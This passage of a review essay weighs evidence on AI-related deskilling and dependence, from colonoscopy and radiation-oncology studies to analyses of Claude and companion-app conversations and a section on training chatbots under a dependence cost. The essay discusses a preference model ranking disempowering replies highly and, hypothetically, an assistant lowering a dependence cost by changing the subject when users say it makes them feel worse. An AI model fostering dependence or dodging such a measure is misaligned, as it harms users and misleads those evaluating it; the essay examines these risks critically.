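The withdrawal experiments show people failing to gain skills, not losing ones they already had. To find deskilling, researchers have to follow people who practised a skill for years before AI arrived, usually professionals at work. Two earlier writers on industrial machinery gave different reasons why lost skill might matter, and these imply different costs.

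### Power and safety

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, the Marxist writer Braverman (1974) argued that managers gain control over workers by taking the planning out of their jobs. A machinist who once studied a drawing and worked out how to cut the part now loads metal into a machine that runs someone else's program. The employer can then hire cheaper people, train them quickly and replace them easily. Deskilling in Braverman's sense happens to jobs, so a machinist who has lost no ability, and would pass any test of unassisted capacity, can still end up with lower pay and less say over the work.

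Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, points out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, including taking over in an emergency. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching the machine, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet taking over requires more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

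A cost function based on Braverman's argument would measure pay, discretion and how easily the employer could replace someone. That cost could be high even in a factory whose machines never break down. A cost function based on Bainbridge's argument would measure how much worse outcomes get when automation fails, and that cost could be high even for a well-paid pilot who enjoys the job. Reducing one cost may not reduce the other. A hospital that kept two highly trained experts on call for AI failures might protect its patients, even if everyone else's work became simpler and worse paid.

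### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known field evidence on AI and deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that turned the AI on or off by date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

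In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the first three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

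Whether the AI seems to have helped depends on the baseline. On days when it was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, about three points higher than on days without AI in the same months but about three points lower than before the AI arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant. Randomised trials of these tools compare results with and without AI over the same period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors worse when they work without it.

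Switching the AI on and off by date stopped doctors from saving it for difficult patients, but other changes between the two periods could still have skewed the comparison. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that tiredness or a tighter schedule could explain the fall in detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

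The five female doctors account for about two thirds of the overall fall in detection rate. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. With so few doctors, sex may have nothing to do with the difference. The best performers may have had the most skill to lose, or their first scores may have been unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise the second possibility, called regression to the mean, for the centres that started with the highest rates.

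The harm to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). However, the main measure left out sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and take more effort to spot.

A before-and-after study like this can show that performance changed, but needs a comparison group to show why. If detection had also fallen over the same months at similar centres without AI, the AI would probably not be the cause. Several years of earlier data would show whether swings of six points were normal. In their reply to published letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

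A separate Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were about the same as at the start. The less experienced doctors therefore seem to have benefited from AI while using it but learned little from it.

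The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, it may be closer to a habit of waiting for the AI's marks than to a lost ability. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results. A real loss is also possible, because the Norwegian study's confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the Polish study is the only direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI.

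### "Intuition rust" in cancer care

Professionals may notice changes that don't show up in performance figures. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with radiation oncology staff whose hospital system had introduced AI for planning treatment. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff work and asked them to think aloud. The 42 participants included doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the plans.

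With AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a senior oncologist said his "intuition is rusting", because he less often sensed that something was wrong with a plan. One dosimetrist who used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without AI. To resist the change, one clinician made a plan without AI every week, and a physicist ran a contest to predict the AI's output.

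These accounts are good evidence of how people's habits and feelings about their work changed, but weaker evidence that they lost ability. The dosimetrist who made fewer alternatives may still have been able to make them, and her plans remained acceptable. Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to plan without AI and report that it took longer than it used to, but they call the exercise informal, give no times, and had no comparison group.

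The research may have affected what people reported. During the year, staff asked for help with overreliance, and the researchers added a display showing which colleagues had changed earlier plans and why. In a workshop, participants began to describe past near-misses as signs of skill erosion, a connection they hadn't made before. They may have recognised a real pattern or found a new way to interpret old events. People can also lose skill without noticing, or worry about a loss that hasn't happened. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report, cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. That figure doesn't show how many had lost skills.

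### Customer-service workers during outages

Some workers have kept their gains from AI when it stopped working. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-service workers at a business software company, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The assistant occasionally failed for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, which provided an unplanned test of how workers performed without it.

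During these outages, workers who had used the assistant finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than they had before getting access to it. The improvement grew with experience, from slight after one month of access to clear after three. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. In *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024), two of these researchers conclude that the assistant doesn't seem to have deskilled the workforce.

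The evidence is less complete than that conclusion implies. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have been unusual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how long each chat took but not whether it solved the problem. The gains with AI also went mostly to newer workers, who had less skill to lose. The most experienced workers gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly while they had the assistant. The outage results are split by how closely workers followed the AI, so we can't tell from them whether the experts kept their skills.

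The workers also got a lot of practice, because they still had to write many of their own replies. Even when the system was working, it made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and on average workers used only 38% of the suggestions they received. Approving a finished treatment plan is a very different way of working, which may explain why these workers learned while some dosimetrists felt they were forgetting.

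Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This suggests that skills can fade over years of reduced practice, so a few months of stable performance can't rule out a later loss.

### Does a lost skill matter if nobody needs it?

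Some skill losses may be a reasonable result of dividing work differently. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can focus more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. More generally, one might claim that a lost skill is a cost only if someone still needs it.

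The most obvious need for unaided skill is as a backup when AI is unavailable, but this need may be small. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that cyber-attacks or IT failures could suddenly leave doctors without AI. If this happened on 1% of days, the average loss across all patients would be 0.06 points, even if AI caused the whole six-point fall in the Polish study. A hospital could also postpone many of the affected examinations. A longer failure would be more serious, and one dosimetrist in Ehsan and colleagues' study feared that staff wouldn't cope if the AI were down for a week. The average also doesn't account for Bainbridge's concern that the cases people have to take over may be the hardest ones.

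Checking the AI can require skill every day. One oncologist told Ehsan and colleagues that in one month the team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that the AI had missed. Staff also knew things that the AI didn't, such as visa restrictions that limited when a foreign patient could have treatment. But checking a plan is different from making one, and a dosimetrist who has become slow at planning by hand may still spot a bad plan immediately. A timed test of manual planning could exaggerate the loss of skill. Planting errors in AI plans and counting how many the staff catch would be a better test. This reason for keeping the skill would disappear if the AI improved until human checks no longer made its plans better.

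The profession may also need future experts and people who can train them. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, argues that firms are saving money by hiring fewer juniors for work that AI can do, and so training fewer future experts. It cites payroll research that found a relative fall of about 16% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Each firm can hope to recruit experts trained elsewhere, but there will be none if every firm does this. Managers who expect to leave before the shortage have even less reason to prevent it.

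The commentary assumes that novel problems will continue to need human experts, but that depends on how AI develops. Part of its evidence is an experiment in which consultants did worse with AI on a task beyond the AI's abilities, but they used GPT-4, which current models far surpass. If AI can handle more of these problems, the profession will need fewer successors, though it may still need some to set goals and take responsibility for decisions. AI can also speed up training, as it seems to have done in customer service, where workers with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed as well as unassisted workers with more than six months' experience.

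Exercising a skill can also be part of a good life. One participant in Ehsan and colleagues' study wanted "to remain a true expert, not an AI's sidekick". Even if the AI never failed and never needed checking, this person would lose something by spending the day approving its plans. It is therefore too narrow to say that a lost skill matters only if someone needs it, unless "need" includes what makes a person's work worthwhile. But people don't value every task this way. Another participant wanted AI to start with "the work that drains us", so an assessor would have to ask people which parts of their work they value.

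### Who bears each loss

A cost calculated only from the user's state would miss many of these losses. If AI did cause the fall in detection in the Polish study, then in about 39 of the 648 patients examined without AI, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. Those patients weren't users of the AI. Other losses fall on people who never meet the user.

| Loss | Who bears it | What an assessor could measure |
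|---|---|---|
| Less control and bargaining power | The professional | Pay, staffing and freedom to overrule the AI |
| Less satisfying work | The professional | Which tasks people want to keep, and how often they still do them |
| Worse performance in an outage | Patients or customers, and the employer | Results without AI, including on unusual cases |
| AI errors that nobody catches | Patients or customers, and whoever is held responsible | The share of planted errors that staff notice |
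| Too few trained successors | Juniors who aren't hired, other employers and future patients | Junior hiring and trainees' skills across the profession |

Some of these losses are hard to attribute to one AI system. A graduate who can't find a first job may never have used the assistant that does the work instead. Changing the assistant's replies wouldn't help that graduate if employers still had no reason to pay for training. The loss should still be counted, but in an assessment of hiring across the profession rather than in a score for each conversation.

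Protecting one person's skill can also harm someone else. If the AI usually makes better treatment plans, a clinician who plans one real case a week by hand to stay in practice may give that patient a worse plan. The clinician could avoid this by practising on old cases, or by comparing the handmade plan with the AI's and using the better one. Either would take working time, so the employer would have to give up some of the 15% it saved.

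## Conversation records and surveys of dependence

Hospitals can count missed growths and time a treatment plan, but nobody keeps such figures on how well people make personal decisions or get through a bad evening. Researchers study dependence in those parts of life by examining people's conversations with AI systems or by surveying them. Either way, they need a rule for telling dependence from heavy use, and their rules differ enough to change who counts as dependent.

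### Dependence in Claude conversations

The largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It mainly studies disempowerment, which occurs when people come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers treat dependence as one of four "amplifying factors" that may make disempowerment more likely, along with emotional attachment, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. Under this framework, even severe dependence is not a harm in itself. Deskilling is not a harm either, unless people need the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

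To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small Claude model removed those with little or no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on each factor as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set that people had also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard for a four-level scale, since a conversation that people rated mild and the model rated moderate would meet it.

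The ratings for dependence rest mainly on what happens when the AI is unavailable:

| Level | How the user manages without the AI | Example from the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normally | Someone who wants help preparing for a performance review |
| Mild | With some discomfort | A medical student who now finds it strange to study alone |
| Moderate | With difficulty and distress | Someone who returns three times in a day about a conflict with their boss |
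| Severe | Hardly at all | Someone who asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat |

The codebook also lists what doesn't count as dependence: long technical sessions, gratitude, consulting the AI about many areas of life if the person can manage without it, and preferring the AI to other sources of help if the person still has those sources and could use them. Calling the AI a friend or speaking to it affectionately counts as attachment unless the person also has trouble functioning. Requests for reassurance or permission fall under the separate ratings for delegated judgements and actions.

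These exclusions keep ordinary use from counting as a cost, but they also leave out some losses. Raters following the codebook rely on what users explicitly say, so a developer who has lost the ability to debug code but hasn't noticed or doesn't mind would get a rating of none.

The codebook seems to classify one of its own examples in two ways. A person with chronic anxiety talks to the AI three or four times a week for six months to calm down. They also see a therapist monthly and have a supportive partner. When the AI is unavailable, they manage by texting their partner or doing breathing exercises, though this is harder and takes longer. The codebook rates this as moderate dependence, but its exclusions include extended emotional conversations by people who keep other support and function normally, which seems to describe the same person. If a cost function applied only to moderate dependence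 or above, this user's cost would depend on which passage the rater followed.

The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about 0.26% of the sample. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the first model wrongly removed around a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to the second. Nearly all these users consulted the AI intensively, and many did so compulsively. About a quarter had no other support they could or would use. Most had some support with gaps that the AI filled, and a smaller group had plenty of support but still relied heavily on the AI.

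Conversations with more severe dependence were also more likely to have the potential for disempowerment and to contain signs that it had occurred. This supports treating dependence as a risk factor. But the same model rated dependence and disempowerment from the same transcript, so the association may partly reflect how it rates any intense conversation.

The amount of use was again a poor guide to risk. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

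Evidence of actual disempowerment was much rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of the latter had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives, then returned to say that the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so they had no regret to express.

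Users' ratings are a poor way to detect such problems. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. It was below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many had recognised the mistake.

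In the same set, signs of disempowerment and its amplifying factors became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. A company that scored dependence this way could see the score rise even if no user had become more dependent.

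### Behaviour and harm on companion apps

People use companion apps for emotional conversations that are rare among general chatbot users. *From Reliance to Overreliance* examines 114 conversations donated for research by 110 adult users of two such apps, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers left out 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play. Three to five people coded each remaining conversation turn by turn and kept the labels that a majority agreed on.

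They used one list of 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and another of 35 kinds of relational harm. Emotional overreliance here means reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or reduces autonomy, rather than the following of wrong advice. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the AI. For example, one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking for his name. His distress at the reply counted as a harm from the AI, but his wife's infidelity did not.

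The researchers score behaviour and harm separately because either can occur without the other. A person may confide in a chatbot every night and benefit from it, and a cruel reply may hurt someone who has no attachment to the chatbot. Separate scores also let the researchers test which behaviours tend to accompany harm. They could not test this for overreliance if its definition already included harm.

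At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), and at least one harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The 63.2% figure can make the behaviours seem more common than they were, because only 9.8% of users' turns contained one. Five conversations accounted for 61% of those turns.

The mildest behaviours were the most common. In 58 conversations, users treated the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy, though this could equally be a game. In 35, they shared details of their private lives. In 16, they sought comfort from the AI in a way that the coders classed as emotional dependence, and in 13 they deferred to it on emotional questions. Users said they didn't need to talk to other people in only five conversations, and only one conversation showed a user returning compulsively to the app.

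The separation between behaviour and harm is incomplete, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which together make up 24 of the 117 instances. In one example of dependency, a user thanks the chatbot because talking to it has brought relief. Counting this as harm assumes that dependence is a loss, which separate scoring should help to test. The count also gives the same weight to conversations whose harms differ widely in seriousness. One of the 12 conversations was a brief chat that turned tense because the user and the chatbot had different senses of humour. In another, a user told the chatbot that she had nothing left to live for.

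### What a charge on behaviour would penalise

Suppose an assessor assigns a cost of one point to every conversation that contains any of the 14 behaviours. This rule would penalise 72 conversations. Only 12 conversations in the study showed visible harm, so at least 60 of the 72 would be penalised despite showing none. Those 60 are 83% of the penalised conversations and 53% of all the conversations in the study.

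Penalising each instance of a behaviour would not solve the problem. Sharing private details and treating the AI as a companion account for 62% of all instances, so an assistant could avoid most of the penalty by discouraging people from confiding in it. Some of those people would lose support that was helping them.

But the 60 conversations without visible harm may still have involved some. The coders could count a harm only if the user expressed it in the chat and connected it with the AI. Someone who slept badly after talking to a chatbot until 3 a.m., or whose friends had stopped calling, might never mention it. Many of the records were also too short to show harms that develop slowly. Among the 63 users whose data included usable timestamps, the median chat history covered 0.1 days (about 2.4 hours).

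We can calculate how much hidden harm would change the result. If a fraction $v$ of harmful conversations contain visible signs of harm, the actual number of harmful conversations is

$$N = \frac{12}{v}.$$

The following table assumes that the coders made no mistakes and that all the harm, visible or hidden, occurred in the 72 conversations with overreliance behaviours.

| Share of harmful conversations in which the harm is visible | Harmful conversations | Penalised conversations without harm |
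|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 60 |
| Half | 24 | 48 |
| A quarter | 48 | 24 |
| One sixth | 72 | 0 |

The same transcripts are therefore consistent with a rule that is wrong five times out of six and with one that is never wrong. More transcripts of the same kind would not show which is closer to the truth, because the missing information is about what happened outside the chat. Researchers could estimate $v$ better by interviewing a random sample of the 60 users, and perhaps people close to them, some months later.

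Scoring only visible harm would penalise few harmless conversations, but the cost would often come too late to prevent the harm. A company could also reduce the cost by making users less likely to complain in the chat, for instance by having the assistant change the subject whenever someone says that talking to it makes them feel worse.

A reasonable compromise is to use behaviours to decide whom to check, and to assign the cost only when there is evidence of loss. The study's researchers make similar recommendations. They advise against acting on isolated signs and suggest looking for behaviours that recur and combine, such as dependence together with deference, exclusivity or distress. They also want stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, so cutting off access to a companion needs more evidence than gently asking for the user's own view.

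Automatic detection would add errors. The researchers tested open-source language models as detectors and found at least one satisfactory set-up for 12 of the 14 behaviours. But one in five turns in the test sets contained the behaviour, and most of the behaviours are much rarer in real conversations. Suppose a detector for claims of exclusivity, such as telling the AI that it alone understands, performs about as well as the best detector in the study. It finds 96% of real cases, and 96% of its flags in the test set are correct, which means it wrongly flags 1% of the other turns. The full collection contains only 16 such claims in 12,726 user turns, so the detector would find about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 127 other turns. Nearly nine in ten of its flags would be false. The real error rate might be lower, because half of the negative examples in the test sets were deliberately difficult.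 Even so, a cost computed from unchecked flags could be based mostly on false ones.

### Scoring the AI's reply

OpenAI's evaluation for emotional reliance scores the model's reply, so it doesn't require judging whether a particular user has suffered harm. The company's 2025 report on sensitive conversations distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In the evaluation, a model replies in conversations that show signs of such a pattern, and a grader checks whether the reply follows OpenAI's guidelines. A good reply might be warm and also support the person's relationships with other people.

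OpenAI's automated grader rated an updated version of GPT-5 as compliant 97% of the time on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI then announced it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

A developer can run such a test before release and directly controls what it measures. But a score of 97% does not mean that 97% of users avoid harmful dependence, because a person could get an exemplary reply every night and still stop seeing friends. The test also uses conversations that already contain signs of attachment, so it can't show whether the model's earlier replies helped create that attachment.

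The published rates measure different things. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment is more than 400 times smaller than the 63.2% of companion-app conversations with overreliance behaviours. OpenAI looked for strong signs among all users of a general chatbot, whereas the companion study counted any of 14 behaviours, some of them mild, among people who had sought out an artificial companion. The 0.26% from Claude is a share of conversations, not users, and one dependent user can have many conversations. None of these figures is an estimate of how many people AI has harmed.

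### Surveys of problematic use

Questionnaires can cover sleep, work and friendships, which transcripts often leave out. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after they took part in the five-week experiment on active AI use. Self-reported dependency had not risen significantly in that experiment. The survey measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

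At the end of the original experiment, participants reported how much they used AI for escape from problems, company, entertainment and practical help. Stronger motives of each kind predicted more problematic use a year later. People who had reported any wish for escape or company scored about half a point higher than those who had reported none.

What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Problematic use had a correlation of 0.69 with use for emotional purposes, such as managing feelings, and 0.44 with frequency of use. Emotional purposes statistically accounted for 52% to 94% of the link between each earlier motive and later problematic use, while frequency accounted for 17% to 39%. The 94% figure was for practical motives, which suggests that some people who came for help with tasks also used AI to handle their feelings. Suh and colleagues warn that these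 percentages are unstable in such a small sample.

The results are a reason to pay attention to emotional use, but they don't show that it causes problems. Suh and colleagues measured emotional purposes and problematic use at the same time, so they can't establish which came first. The two measures also overlap, because the problematic-use questionnaire they adapted covers turning to the AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. Five weeks of assigned social and emotional use had no detectable effect on problematic use a year later, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

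The low scores are also only weak evidence that dependence is rare. Suh and colleagues removed two items from the original questionnaire, one about anxiety and irritability without access and one about failed attempts to cut down, because a separate dependence scale in their survey measured similar things. Those two items are close to the criteria in the Claude codebook and to what would identify an unwilling user under a standard of reflective endorsement. The survey may also have missed some of the people most at risk, since 74% of those who did not complete the follow-up had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who did.

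### People who call themselves dependent

Researchers can ask people directly whether they feel dependent instead of setting a threshold. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74 people) agreed that they were dependent, but the same people mostly disagreed with the statements meant to identify dependence on existing AI dependence scales. Their median response to being emotionally dependent on chatbots was the strongest possible disagreement, the same as for the other participants.

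These scales draw heavily on addiction research, whereas the young adults described using AI for everything, saving time, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional work. Only five of the 74 mentioned companionship. The 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but Milton and colleagues found no clear difference in session length. Scoring costs by conversation length would therefore not have identified the 74.

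Milton and colleagues conclude that existing measures don't match people's experience of dependence. This is plausible, but some participants may also have used "dependent" to mean that they used AI often. One said that regularly using AI for quick information, writing and planning made them feel dependent, but such use need not involve any loss. Others described more serious effects. A programmer who had moved from writing code to reviewing it felt their coding skills starting to atrophy. A student was getting better grades but learning less. Another participant struggled to make a decision without first talking to a chatbot.

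These people would need different assessments. Their accounts suggest that the programmer may be losing skills, the student may be missing out on learning, and the third person may be losing some autonomy. Scoring them all the same because they chose the same answer on a questionnaire would ignore the most useful part of what they said.

Some newer scales separate types of dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes one, LLM-D12, that distinguishes instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks, from relational dependency, which is emotional. If the two scores were added together, a programmer who can't work without an assistant could get the same total as a lonely person who can't get through the evening without one. Keeping the scores separate would allow a budget for each, though neither subscale measures how well someone manages without an assistant.

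### What people want to keep doing themselves

A loss matters more if it affects something people wanted to keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about handing tasks to an AI agent. Each participant rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life and work. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than those involving mental health, physical health or their profession.

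Participants wanted less automation if they worried it would take away personal fulfilment. They wanted more if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas, but once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors, these worries were not associated with how much automation people wanted. In written answers, participants often said they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or made the final decision.

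These preferences could help set a baseline. If someone wants to keep choosing their own medical treatment, losing the ability to weigh the options should count for more than forgetting how to book a flight.

But broad task categories are too coarse for this purpose. Communication was among the areas people were most willing to hand over, yet the messages that Claude users regretted sending were also communication. The same person may be happy for AI to answer a landlord and later wish they had written to a former partner themselves. The survey also measures people's reactions to imagined situations. Someone who says they would never use AI for emotional support may do so after a bad week, and may or may not be worse off for it.

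### One user, several scores

Researchers using these methods could score the same person very differently. Under the Claude ratings, the codebook's anxious user has moderate dependence. On the companion-app list, their remarks about needing the chatbot in order to calm down would probably count as an overreliance behaviour, but not as harm unless the chatbot made them feel worse. OpenAI's evaluation would score the chatbot's replies, not the user's condition. On Suh and colleagues' survey, the user would report a strong emotional purpose but might score low for problematic use if using the chatbot didn't disrupt the rest of their life. If asked directly whether they were dependent, they could reasonably say yes or no.

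None of these scores includes a baseline, so they can't show whether the person copes worse than they would have without the AI. Six months of conversations may have reduced their ability to calm themselves, or may have helped them through a period that would otherwise have been much harder. Breathing exercises may have been slow to work for them even before they started using the AI.

Transcripts record what people said at the time, so they don't rely on memory, and they can cover far more people than interviews. But they show a user's partner or therapist only if the user mentions them. The Claude study examined each conversation in isolation, so it could detect a habit built up over months only if the user described it. It also couldn't determine whether someone who closed the chat went to bed, called a friend or opened another chatbot.

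Surveys cover more of a person's life than conversation records do, but they rely on that person's insight, which dependence may impair. Someone who always asks an AI whether they are handling things well may also ask it whether they are dependent, and answer the survey accordingly. People misjudge their own abilities even without such influence. The Turkish students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did not realise that they had learned less than their classmates. Surveys can also overstate dependence, as when someone who uses AI constantly but would be fine without it reports being dependent because the habit makes them uneasy.

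Transcript ratings share part of this weakness when they rely on explicit statements. Raters have evidence for a high score when a user worries aloud about needing the AI too much, but none when a user has stopped thinking about it. If an assistant's interaction cost were based on these ratings, the assistant would be penalized for conversations in which users reflect on their dependence, even though such reflection may be the first step towards cutting down.

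A stronger study would use several methods to follow the same volunteers. They could share their conversations, answer the same questions every few months, and let researchers interview someone who knows them well. Some could also agree to spend randomly chosen weeks without the AI, which would directly test how they manage without it. Researchers would have to exclude anyone in crisis, for whom losing support could be dangerous, so the results would be least informative about the people with the most at stake.

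*From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that monitoring for relational risk could itself become surveillance, particularly if companies kept the results as user profiles or used them to increase engagement. Donated chats also contain secrets about partners and relatives who never agreed to take part. Periodic studies of volunteers would expose fewer people than continuously scoring every user, but volunteers may differ from users who would never let anyone read their conversations.

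## Training AI systems under a dependence cost

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. A rater comparing a finished algebra solution with a hint can judge which is more helpful now, but the exam that would show which taught the student more may be weeks away. A developer who wants to penalise lost learning therefore needs a signal from outside the conversation, or a dependence cost that stands in for that signal.

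### Alignment myopia

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean training that focuses on immediate preferences and pays too little attention to later consequences. Ratings capture speed, relief and confidence because users experience them during the conversation. A rater judging one reply can't see a skill weaken or a friendship suffer from neglect over many conversations. The paper cites the cancer-care study by Ehsan and colleagues as evidence that expertise eroded, which is more than that study can support. But the paper's argument about ratings holds even if such losses are rare.

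Training a model on written principles doesn't solve the problem by itself, because this training still mostly scores outputs in isolation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's disempowerment study also examined a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes ranked a reply that could disempower the user above one without that potential.

Optimising for longer-term outcomes helps only if the developer measures the right ones. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender systems moved from optimising clicks to optimising "long-term value", which platforms mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. Someone who couldn't manage daily life without a chatbot would score very well on that measure.

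Anderson and colleagues propose rewarding later outcomes instead, such as less regret and sustained progress towards a person's goals. This is difficult because studies that follow people for months are hard to scale, and developers usually get the results after they have trained the model. Denton and colleagues call for new ways to turn such evidence into training objectives, but don't provide one.

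### A tutor with three costs

Tutoring is a simpler case because the student is there to learn and a tutor can test learning often. In *MC-CPO* (mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation), Olukola and Rahimi (2026) train a policy that chooses which concept a student should work on next. The policy is a fully worked example of a constrained system that tracks a person's changing abilities, though it isn't a language model and its costs measure poor teaching rather than dependence.

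The system keeps a mastery vector $K_t$, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each concept, which estimates how well the student knows it at step $t$. A graph records which concepts are prerequisites for others. The policy may teach concept $v$ only if the student's mastery of every prerequisite $u$ has reached a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{allowed}(K_t) = \{\,v : K_t(u) \ge \theta \ \text{ for every prerequisite } u \text{ of } v\,\}.$$

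The larger experiments set $\theta$ at 0.7, so a student with 0.8 for fractions and 0.5 for ratios couldn't yet get a lesson that requires both. The policy gives forbidden lessons a probability of zero, so it never selects one, however engaging it is. More lessons become available as the student learns.

The policy chooses among the allowed lessons to maximise engagement. The reward includes a bonus for novelty and a deduction for difficulty, but it doesn't include mastery. Three costs, each with its own budget, are meant to stop the policy from simply keeping students busy. The first applies when a student keeps seeing material without measurable gain. The second penalises too little cognitive demand, so that the policy doesn't fall back on hints and encouragement. The third penalises steps that earn reward without raising mastery.

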